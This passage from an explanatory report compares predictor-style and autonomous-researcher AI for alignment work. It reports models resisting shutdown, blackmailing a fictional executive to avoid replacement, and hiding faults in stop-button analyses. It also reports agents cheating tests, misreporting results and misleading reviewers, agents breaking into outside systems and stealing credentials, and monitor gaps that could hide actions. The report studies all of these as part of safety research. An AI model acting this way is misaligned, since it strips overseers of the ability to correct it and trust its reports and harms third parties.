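The research behind the assessment includes both crisp and fuzzy tasks. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp when experts can agree on the result, such as whether a proof is valid or a program works, and fuzzy when it has no clear standard of success. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Reviewers then tend to err in the same direction, so adding more of them doesn't help. Bowkis and colleagues put three parts of the assessment in this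 group: judging what can be learned from proxies, combining evidence, and deciding which research to pursue.

Whole fields have made such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a substance that supposedly carried light, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give it up. Physics recovers from such errors because experiments eventually contradict wrong ideas. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, and that alignment research can't rely on it at all. An overly optimistic assessment may not come to light until a misaligned system is released.

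Expert review is also inconsistent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. Adding reviewers would make decisions more consistent, but it would not remove a bias that all the reviewers share.

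### Why an AI's mistakes may be harder to spot

People make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect worse from AI, partly because of how agents learn. If training rewards research that human judges approve of, it penalises only the mistakes the judges notice.

Suppose an agent's early reports contain 100 errors, and reviewers notice 80. Training removes 70 of those 80 and none of the other 20. The reports are now better, with only 30 errors, but reviewers notice just 10 of them. The share of errors they catch has fallen from four-fifths to one-third. Because they see far fewer errors than before, they will probably trust the reports more than they should.

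Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can tell what is being tested. A reviewer could catch that mistake. But language models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might also recognise a test from details that no human reader would notice.

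Reviewers who receive hundreds of papers have little time for each, which also makes errors harder to catch. Eventually, a method for aligning a much more capable system might depend on concepts that people can't understand, and then they couldn't check it even with unlimited time.

Human scientists also work for the approval of journals and employers, so the pressure on agents differs in degree. Bowkis and colleagues think it is stronger for agents, but they don't measure how many errors survive review in human and AI research. A laboratory can also rerun agents' experiments cheaply and keep complete records of them. It is unknown whether these advantages make up for agents' errors being harder to detect.

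### Ten papers and one assumption

Even if every paper is sound within its stated uncertainty, the laboratory can make a mistake when it combines their results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming but all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave. They give no numbers, so the ones that follow are only an illustration.

Suppose the chance of scheming is 20% before anyone reads the ten papers, which makes the odds one to four. Each paper reports a result three times as likely from a safe system as from a scheming one. If the papers are independent, these ratios multiply to 3^10, or 59,049. The odds of scheming then fall to one to 236,196, or about 4 in a million.

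Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that in this case a scheming system would have produced the same good results as a safe one. Let k be the likelihood of the ten results from a scheming system divided by their likelihood from a safe one. Then

k = 0.1 + 0.9 × 3^−10,

P(scheming | papers) = 0.2k / (0.2k + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

The laboratory that treated the papers as independent has underestimated the risk nearly 6,000 times.

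| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming with a 10% chance that the shared theory is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

After about five papers, more of the same kind add almost nothing. But a single equally strong paper that doesn't depend on the theory would cut the risk from 2.4% to 0.8%. Research on the theory itself that lowered the chance that it is false from 10% to 4% would also help, reducing the risk left after the ten papers to about 1%. An autonomous researcher that can easily produce ninety more papers of the same kind should therefore spend its time on something else.

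Unanimous results can even be a sign of bias. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) considers police line-ups in which witnesses identify a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. It assumes that 1% of line-ups are biased, and that in those, 90% of witnesses choose the suspect whether or not he is guilty. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can then make his guilt 95% certain. After the first few, each additional witness who agrees makes guilt less likely, because perfect agreement is more typical of a biased line-up than of a fair one.

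The same can happen with the ten papers. In the table, a false theory makes favourable results no more common than a safe system would. Suppose instead that a sound paper is favourable 75% of the time for a safe system and 25% for a scheming one, but a false theory makes 95% of papers favourable for either. Three favourable papers out of three then lower the chance of scheming from 20% to 5.1%, but ten out of ten bring it back to 12%.

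AI reviewers can also miss the common source. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents drew on a shared feed of evidence. Acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50% both when the group voted and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the reports. The proposed remedy is for each report to record which evidence supports a conclusion and which connections an agent added itself. This would let the laboratory see that its ten papers depend on one theory.

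That works for assumptions somebody has written down. Bowkis and colleagues expect other links to remain unknown, since the agents share weights and training data, and the human reviewers share biases. The links can also change. If Agent N+1 learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do so fails at once. The laboratory could ask an agent to pick a few decisive papers and combine only those, but would then depend on the agent's choice.

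### Which of these problems a predictor shares

The full Scientist AI doesn't learn from human approval, so its errors shouldn't be concentrated where reviewers are least able to catch them. This is an advantage over the autonomous researcher. The stopgap version lacks this advantage because it is a fine-tuned language model whose earlier training rewarded pleasing answers.

The predictor is just as exposed to shared errors, because all its answers come from one model. One false assumption could lower its estimates for three separate dangers, so three low estimates aren't necessarily three independent reasons for confidence. Asking it the same question in different words can reveal a contradiction, but the second answer isn't independent of the first.

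In principle, the predictor should be better at combining evidence. If it started with a 10% chance that the theory was false and calculated a true posterior, it would arrive at the 2.4% without anyone pointing out the link between the papers. If it started with only a 0.01% chance, it would report a risk of about 0.003%. The calculation would still be correct, and the error would be in the starting belief, which nobody is likely to check.

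Unfamiliar mistakes are a problem for both designs. With the autonomous researcher, a reviewer can at least find the experiment strange or ask for the data. When the Scientist AI gives a figure of 0.5%, the reviewer has much less to question, although the AI should also be able to give the theories behind its answer.

The computer engineer Wei Dai suggests, in an online discussion of handing alignment research to AI, that honest mistakes may be the more serious danger. If an AI doesn't really try, it will also do badly on easy tasks, where people will notice. But an AI that tries hard and isn't good enough may produce solutions to hard problems that look right to people and to the AI itself. This problem would remain even if the predictor plan got rid of dishonesty.

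### Misreported work and tests that models recognise

Evidence on how often errors go unnoticed is indirect, because researchers can count only the errors they find. Some of it comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Besides the false claims of GPT-5.5, Bowkis and colleagues cite a finding from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 that the model, by default, tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. The two figures measure different behaviour, so they can't be used to rank the models.

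Bowkis and colleagues add that this behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder, and that many of these errors are still fairly easy to catch. The figures therefore show that models often cheat or misreport when they can't do the work, but they don't show how often this would fool a reviewer.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, that test doesn't sample its ordinary behaviour. Suppose a system recognises 99% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then only about 300 of 30,000 clean tests provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the rule of three supports an upper limit on risk of 1% instead of 0.01%.

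Researchers already design experiments to account for models recognising tests. In their experiments on larger models, Anthropic's automated researchers had to discard any training method that made a model more aware of being tested. Otherwise, a better score might only have meant that the model had become better at recognising tests. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents that they were in an evaluation, partly because hiding this from capable models is increasingly impractical. Models can also mistake real situations for tests, as when Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that a real company was part of a simulation. These cases weaken the evidence that a long run of clean tests provides, though they don't show how much bad behaviour tests currently miss.

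### Ten failures that people had already described

Automated research looks most reliable when people have defined success beforehand. In the main experiments of *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one failure at a time, such as flattery or deception, in small open models. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour on one processor, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. One more benchmark, which the agents never saw, tested whether the improvement was real.

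The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark for all ten failures. But when agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. This error was discovered only because someone had held back a second measure.

To guard against dishonest work, the project also required each agent to describe its method before seeing any results, and a monitor compared the description with the code. A later scan found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score. In ten, it built training data to resemble the benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and that was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked.

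The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitors found. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the suspected cases, so it may have had the same blind spots in both roles. The study cautions that its agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The optimizer's curse inflates some of the results too. The best agent method beat the best idea from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. But the agents' score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, and the humans had no chance to revise their ideas.

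A similar problem affects the experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The main experiments used that audit as an independent check, but this experiment used it as the target. The 65% is therefore weaker evidence that the model had improved.

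The study exists in two versions. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), the version on Anthropic's blog, contrasts "an objective benchmark" with a fallible human judge. The other version refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" and limits its title to well-characterized failures. This narrower wording is more accurate, because fallible people choose the benchmarks. Both versions can support the claim that agents reduce failures for which a good test exists. Unknown or rare failures have no benchmark, and the other version lists them first among the ways automated alignment could go wrong.

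### Two questions without a known answer

Kirgis and colleagues studied research with no fixed score, using what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer them. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

The agents did nearly all the engineering on their own, but both papers failed clearly, scoring two and one out of six. One task was to design a detector that warns when new data differ from the data a model can handle. After its early attempts failed, the agent argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called generalizing from a few unsuccessful signals a "'proof by example' fallacy".

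The mistake was an overly broad conclusion from honest experiments, which is close to what Bowkis and colleagues fear. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking, and the agents even dropped attractive claims when the data didn't support them. The equivalent mistake in a safety assessment would be to conclude that nothing can provoke bad behaviour after trying six ways that all failed.

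The agent's own AI reviewer had spotted the flaw, objecting that a negative result on six hand-designed statistics didn't prove the general claim. Across many rounds of revision, the agents responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers, which had recommended accepting early drafts. An error can therefore be found in time and still go uncorrected if the agent treats a fatal objection as a minor comment.

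The experiment can't show how good the AI reviewers were. They never recommended acceptance in the agents' own review process, but both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. The main agent, which had instructions to verify its helper agents' work, caught all five known cases in which they invented or misreported results. It and the researchers may have missed others.

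The study is small, covering two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of its leading researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, and they acknowledge that this may have affected their judgement. Repeating one task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced mostly the same failures. The results give some reassurance for now, because experts could easily see what was wrong. But these experts had spent months on the same questions and could compare the papers with their own findings, which nobody at the laboratory will be able to do when an agent reports on a new kind of system.

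### Looking for errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for tasks that people can't judge well. One is to train them on similar tasks with checkable answers, such as predicting the results of alignment experiments, and hope the skill carries over. To know whether it has, people must either judge the hard tasks anyway or understand generalisation well enough to predict whether the skill will transfer.

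The other is scalable oversight, which breaks a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can handle. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue until they narrow the dispute to one point that a person can decide. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of these smaller judgements will still be hard, and that existing methods have no good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on one another. For example, a judge could assess each of the ten papers correctly but combine the results wrongly and still arrive at 4 in a million.

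They also suggest condensing a large body of research into a few new studies. The agent doing this would score highly if another agent could predict the original conclusions from the new studies. People would have less to read, but studies that preserved the ten papers' conclusions could also preserve their false theory.

A more direct proposal is to plant errors. One team would have an agent hide mistakes in a collection of papers, and another would search for them with help from other agents. Suppose the second team finds 15 of 20 planted errors and 30 that nobody planted. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the collection held about 40 unplanted errors, and about ten remain. If training has already removed the mistakes that reviewers notice, the unplanted errors will be harder to find than the planted ones, and more than ten will remain.

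## Which failures can be stopped and undone

Some errors will get past every check, and the laboratory will find them only after it has acted on them. It then has to stop the system that made the error, repair the system so that it doesn't repeat the error, and undo the effects of what the system has already done. Succeeding at one of these doesn't guarantee succeeding at the others. For example, a company can switch off a faulty email program in a second and fix it in a week, and still be unable to get back the private messages the program sent to strangers.

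### When waiting is worth its cost

Since at least the 1970s, economists have studied decisions that can't be undone. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analysed projects that permanently change the natural environment. Suppose a government is considering flooding a valley for a dam. If it waits and learns that few people value the valley, it can still build, but if it builds first and then learns that the valley was precious, it can't get the valley back. In this sense, a decision is irreversible when it destroys an option that people might want back once they know more.

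The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. Delay has this value only if the outcome is uncertain and people might learn more while they wait. For example, a laboratory that postpones a release for a month but runs no tests gains no quasi-option value.

Suppose the new system brings a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it isn't, and the chance that it is unsafe is 2%. Releasing it now is worth

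0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2.

The laboratory could instead wait and run a test that costs 1, catches 90% of flaws and never raises a false alarm. It would cancel the release if the test found a flaw. Waiting is then worth

0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 0.1 × 1,000 − 1 = 6.8.

Waiting for the test changes the expected value from negative to positive. But if the loss is only 20, releasing now is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 8.76, so releasing now is better. Waiting becomes the better choice once the loss exceeds about 56.

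The same flaw could cause the smaller loss in a system that the laboratory can recall and clean up after, but the laboratory has to notice the problem early. If the loss is 20 when the laboratory catches the problem early and 1,000 when it doesn't, releasing now is better only if the chance of catching it early is above about 96%. The developers in the 2026 incidents took up to three months to notice some break-ins, so their chance of catching a problem early was far below that.

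The calculation also uses numbers that the laboratory may get from its flawed AI. If the predictor puts the chance of an unsafe system at 0.1% when the true chance is 2%, releasing now appears slightly better than waiting to test (8.99 against 8.89). The laboratory then skips the test and loses 17 points on average, because releasing now is really worth −10.2 and waiting is worth 6.8. If an autonomous researcher designs the test and it catches only half of all flaws, waiting to test is worth −1.2, which is worse than never releasing the system.

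For the worst outcomes, there may be no credible probability to put into the formula. Bengio and colleagues (2025) argue that this calls for the precautionary principle, which means carefully evaluating a possibly catastrophic risk before taking it. They cite its earlier use in research on dangerous viruses and in geoengineering. The principle favours waiting, but delay can also do permanent harm, for instance by postponing a cure that the new system would have helped to find.

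### Switching off and repairing a predictor

A predictor should be easy to stop if its design works. The "disinterested" predictor of Bengio and colleagues is trained to have no stake in any outcome, including its own shutdown. If training accidentally gave it a hidden goal, it might exaggerate the harm of switching it off, but it would have no other way to resist as long as it could only return answers.

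Dealing with whatever depends on the predictor is harder. If it serves as a guardrail for a group of agents, switching it off could leave them running unchecked. To prevent that, the laboratory would need ordinary software that blocks the agents' every action when no forecast arrives. Staff who use the predictor for hundreds of decisions a day might also be slow to give it up.

The laboratory could repair the predictor by retraining it on better data or with different starting beliefs. A disinterested predictor has no reason to oppose this either. But the laboratory has to know what was wrong, and the checks that missed the original flaw may also miss a failed repair.

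The predictor has one clear advantage here because it keeps no memory between questions. The laboratory can put every old question to the repaired version and see which answers change. If a forecast for an earlier release moves from 0.5% to 3%, staff know which decision to reopen. This takes little effort if they kept the questions and recorded what they used each answer for.

But the list only shows which answers were wrong. By then the laboratory may have released a system, chosen a design for the next one or published a paper, and other people may have built on all of these.

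### How long wrong findings survive

A scientific journal can formally withdraw a wrong finding by retracting the paper, which means publishing a notice that readers should not rely on it. Several studies have tracked what happens after a retraction.

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 7,813 retracted papers in biomedicine and found 13,252 passages in which later papers cited one of them after its retraction. Only 722 of these passages (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction, and the rest discussed the papers much as earlier authors had. Citations died out as the retracted papers got older, but sound papers also tend to be cited less with age.

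*Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* (2024) covers research on small molecules that might serve as signs of disease. Of 792 retracted articles that had any citations, 621 gained at least one after retraction, for a total of 6,327 post-retraction citations. The median number was one within six months of retraction and 23 within 66 months. About 30% of the articles had more citations after retraction than before, partly because articles retracted quickly had little time to collect citations beforehand.

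Later authors often cite retracted work with approval. Bar-Ilan and Halevi (2017), in *Post retraction citations in context*, read 238 documents that cited retracted articles and found that the vast majority of citations were positive, even for some articles with fabricated data. Their sample included only retracted articles with more than ten recent citations, so it leaves out those that researchers had mostly stopped citing.

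Some readers of a retracted paper may never have seen a retraction notice. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* (2023) found that only 98 of the 120 retracted papers it sampled were clearly labelled as retracted in at least one public version. This matters because much alignment research appears as computer science papers.

These numbers probably overstate the damage, since many citations are background remarks that the later work doesn't depend on. But they also understate the problem because they include only errors that somebody found and announced. They would leave out a wrong forecast that staff quoted in a meeting, for example, because nobody publishes retraction notices for those.

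A laboratory could do better than the journals internally, because it can record which decisions relied on which answers and order staff to revisit those decisions. It cannot order outside companies and researchers who used its results to do the same.

### Why an agent might resist correction

With an autonomous researcher, even stopping and repairing may be difficult, because the agent can act to prevent them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, use "corrigible" for an agent that cooperates when its developers try to correct it, even if its goals give it a reason to resist. They list four conditions. The agent must:

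- tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to change it or turn it off;
- not manipulate or deceive its programmers;
- tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the fault;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new agents it builds.

An agent's goal can give it a reason to resist correction even if it has no fear of death. Suppose an autonomous researcher's goal is to get new systems approved, and staff want to retrain it to look for faults. Retraining would lead to fewer approvals, so it is a bad outcome according to the agent's current goal. The agent could have this reason to resist even if it knew exactly what its developers intended.

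One possible remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down when staff press a stop button. Soares and colleagues prove that a reward of the wrong size gives the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose an agent expects 10 points from finishing its work, and staff have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The agent can give up one point's worth of work to either hide a fault, which cuts that chance to 10%, or behave alarmingly, which raises it to 90%. The table gives the agent's expected score.

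| Reward for shutting down | Just does its work | Hides a fault | Behaves alarmingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent does best by hiding the fault if the reward is too low, and by frightening the staff into pressing the button if it is too high. At exactly 10, the agent does equally well whether or not the button is pressed, so it has no reason to do either. But it also has no reason to repair a broken button or to put one in the agents it builds.

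Soares and colleagues argue that a penalty for deception doesn't solve the problem, because the agent would still gain from finding ways to mislead people that the penalty's definition didn't cover. None of the methods they examined met all their conditions.

The condition about new agents is especially important in a bootstrapping plan, where the researcher's job is to help build a successor. An agent that shuts down whenever anyone asks might still build a successor that doesn't.

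In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that arguments of this kind establish a serious danger. He points out that a request to stop also gives the agent information. If people urgently ask it to shut down, it should conclude that carrying on may be more harmful than it thought. An agent that cares about people's wishes may then prefer to stop.

His reply works well for an agent that has roughly the right aims and a mistaken belief, such as one that thinks a real company is a simulation, but not for an agent that is indifferent to the harm. Thorstad accepts this, but says that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that agents would be that indifferent, and that the difficulty of perfectly aligning an agent doesn't show it.

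Thorstad also warns that making agents easy to stop can make them less useful. One method is to train agents to be neutral about how long they run. He imagines a game that ends after two steps unless the agent presses a button, which adds three more steps and lets it collect an extra coin. A neutral agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, however many coins the long one offers. An autonomous researcher trained this way might be easy to shut down but do little to keep a month-long experiment running.

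### What the shutdown experiments found

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models would allow a shutdown. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

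The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interrupted its task, but only 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

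Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the test in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025) and offered a simpler explanation. They read the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that it was trying to finish what it saw as its main task, and that it often took the warning as part of a puzzle. When they stated clearly that shutdown came first, Gemini stopped resisting, and the same wording worked on o3 and o4-mini. All the models complied when told to shut down only after finishing the problems.

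They conclude that unclear instructions explain the behaviour and that this test is a poor way to look for a drive to survive, but they don't rule one out.

A critic replied in the comments on the post that this misses what is worrying. An agent that avoids shutdown to finish a task is already reasoning that staying on helps it reach its goal, and the same reasoning applies to almost any goal. An explicit instruction can remove one unwanted behaviour, but developers can't list every such behaviour in advance. A defender of the post answered that the danger is much more manageable if agents follow priorities that developers set in plain language.

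The discussion also covered an experiment by Anthropic in which models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid replacement. Most still did so when they had no explicit goal, and when the emails said that the replacement had the same goals. Unclear priorities between two instructions can't fully explain these results. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the situation.

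The dispute affects how hard the repair would be. If unclear instructions cause the resistance, the laboratory can fix it by rewording them. If the cause is a drive from training, the laboratory has to retrain the agent, and may not be able to tell whether the drive has gone or the agent has learned to hide it. Thorstad adds that the experiment covered a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the difficulty came from Grok 4. The named models all date from 2025, so their rates may be a poor guide to those of later models.

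In the experiment, the models could tamper with the script that was meant to stop them. A laboratory can also stop an agent without its cooperation by cutting power to the servers, as long as every copy runs on machines that the laboratory controls.

### What a stopped agent leaves behind

An agent's effects can persist even if it shuts down immediately. Anthropic described several more break-ins in its IPO filing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). In one, an early version of a model was working on an impossible test task when it found a stored password and gained administrator access to an outside system. The model took more login details, changed settings and read one person's private data.

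The owner of that system can replace the passwords, and can restore the settings if somebody works out which ones the agent changed. Nobody can undo the exposure of the private data. An escaped copy of the agent would be worse, because it could keep acting after the laboratory had switched off the original.

Code is also difficult to recall once other people use it. When OpenAI set its own agents to test its defences, they found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, made before anyone knew the fault was a security risk. But Brotli's developers hadn't released a new version, so users went months without the fix. Similarly, if an autonomous researcher contributed flawed monitoring code to a public project, correcting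 the original wouldn't correct the copies already installed.

Cleanup may be needed in many places. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It can supply records, but each organisation has to search its own systems.

Even an autonomous researcher that never breaks into anything leaves much behind, including training data, tests, code and the successor it helped to train. Flaws in these are harder to trace than a stolen password, because the laboratory asked for the work and has probably put it to use.

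### When developers stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted their work several times in 2026, which provides some evidence about whether developers can stop. OpenAI explained its summer pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Most of the other details come from press reports, including Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* and *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

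| What the developer stopped | Trigger | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that its model Astra might have critical cyberattack skills | Two weeks; the largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, 20 September: training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access |
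| OpenAI, late September: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests found more deception and more actions beyond what users had authorised | Cancelled | OpenAI planned to train the underlying model further for later versions |
| Anthropic, disclosed in October: the start of training for a new base model | Concern that somebody might steal its models | More than a month | Stronger protection against theft |
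| Anthropic, announced 30 November: the start of training for its next model | No incident, according to the company | At least six weeks, from November to January | A 14-day wait before a new model may help build later ones |

These cases show that a developer can halt its own training for weeks, even when this is expensive. OpenAI also responded quickly to the July attack once it discovered that agents had compromised its research systems. On 20 July, it shut down the service its training agents used, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

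Detection had been the slow part. OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

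Most of the changes made the models' surroundings safer without changing the models' aims. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, OpenAI resumed training with its leading models offline, practising on stored copies of web pages. OpenAI called keeping them offline the responsible choice given the current state of alignment research and monitoring, and it didn't claim that containing the problem had solved it.

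The containment may not be complete either. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the two groups it had patched everything that affected the safeguards in use, but they had not verified the patches.

The shelved release is the closest real case to the deployment example. OpenAI tested a new model, found that it fell short of the company's standards and held it back. Moon (2026) also reports this decision in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The tests found the flaws because the model misbehaved more often than earlier versions, and a subtle flaw would not have raised the rate of misbehavior.

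The case also shows that a model can improve in one respect while getting worse in another. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that GPT-6.1 Astra had overcome an earlier tendency to be lazy but was more deceptive. Her remarks don't establish that one change caused the other, but a laboratory that repairs a flaw would be wise to test again for others.

Commercial pressure limits how long developers are willing to wait. Anthropic told investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Its 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended, though he said the company might lengthen it. Anthropic has also suspended public releases of new frontier models, and Amodei said it would extend the training delay if its safety work hadn't progressed enough by January. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's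 latest AI model* reports that in the same essay he called a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

In all five cases, the developer was stopping something it still controlled. No developer had to recall a system that customers relied on or one that had spread to outside machines.

### When both plans lead to the same failure

A laboratory could follow wrong advice from its AI and release a misaligned system more capable than any before it. The predictor may have estimated a 3% risk as 0.5%, or the autonomous researcher may have treated ten papers that share an assumption as independent evidence. Once the new system is in use, the harm depends on that system's goals and capabilities, and hardly at all on which AI gave the advice.

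In this situation, the laboratory can switch off the predictor without resistance, but doing so doesn't affect the system the laboratory has already released. If that system is not corrigible, it may hide its faults, copy itself or persuade customers that they can't do without it. The laboratory would need help with the repair, and its most capable adviser would be the AI that had just been wrong. The worst outcome is what Bengio and colleagues describe as a potentially irreversible loss of human control, after which nobody could do any of the three jobs.

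The plans can still differ in how well the emergency measures work. An autonomous researcher may have written the monitoring software and the shutdown mechanism as well as the safety assessment. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the assessment wrongly clears a dangerous system and a 5% chance that the shutdown mechanism fails. Both failures would happen in about one release in 1,000 if they are independent, but could happen together in as many as one in 50 if the same false assumption causes both.

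Under the predictor plan, people would design the shutdown mechanism, so its faults should be less related to the faults in the forecast. This is less true if the designers ask the same predictor whether their mechanism will work.

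## How errors carry over into later forecasts and later systems

A bootstrapping plan repeats the deployment decision with every new generation of AI, so an unnoticed flaw in one generation can affect all later ones.

### When errors shrink and when they grow

In the simplest case, every generation has the same small chance of an unnoticed failure, and the failures are independent. If that chance is 2%, the chance of at least one failure in ten generations is

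1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%.

It passes 50% at the 35th generation.

The result changes if the failures have a common cause. Suppose every generation's safety assessment relies on the same theory, which has a 2% chance of being false. The chance of any failure then stays at 2% however many generations follow, but if the theory is false, all the assessments fail. The result also changes if checks get less effective as systems become more capable. If the chance of failure starts at 2% and grows by a fifth with each generation, the chance of at least one failure in ten generations is 42%.

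Many flaws are a matter of degree, so it helps to follow their size as well. Let e(n) be the error in generation n, such as the number of percentage points by which its safety assessment understates the risk. Let a be the share of that error that passes to the next generation, and b the new error that each generation adds. Then

e(n+1) = a × e(n) + b.

If the error starts at zero, then after n steps it is b × (1 − aⁿ) / (1 − a), or b × n if a = 1. The table uses b = 1.

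| Share passed on (a) | Error after 3 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Settles at 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.9 | Settles at 5 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 10 | 20 | Grows steadily |
| 1.2 | 3.6 | 26 | 187 | Grows ever faster |

If a is below 1, the error settles at b / (1 − a). If a is above 1, the error keeps growing, and better work in each generation, which lowers b, only delays it. For example, when a is 1.2, halving b means the error reaches 26 three or four generations later.

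Correction can bring a below 1. Suppose a flaw would grow by a factor g if nobody did anything about it, and people and AI together remove a share c of it in each generation. Then

a = g × (1 − c).

With g at 1.2, they have to remove more than a sixth of the flaw each time for the error to shrink. If they remove a third, a is 0.8. If they remove only a tenth because the next systems are harder to check, a rises to 1.08 and the error grows each time.

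A laboratory would have trouble telling these cases apart early on. After three steps, the unnoticed error is 2.4 in one case and 3.6 in another. Different flaws also have different values of a, and the flaw with the largest value eventually dominates. After 12 generations, a flaw that starts at size 0.01 and grows by a fifth per generation has overtaken one that starts at size 1 and shrinks by a fifth per generation.

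### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A predictor can pass errors to its successors because people act on its forecasts, their actions change what happens, and developers train the next predictor on the results. Researchers call a forecast that influences its own outcome a performative prediction.

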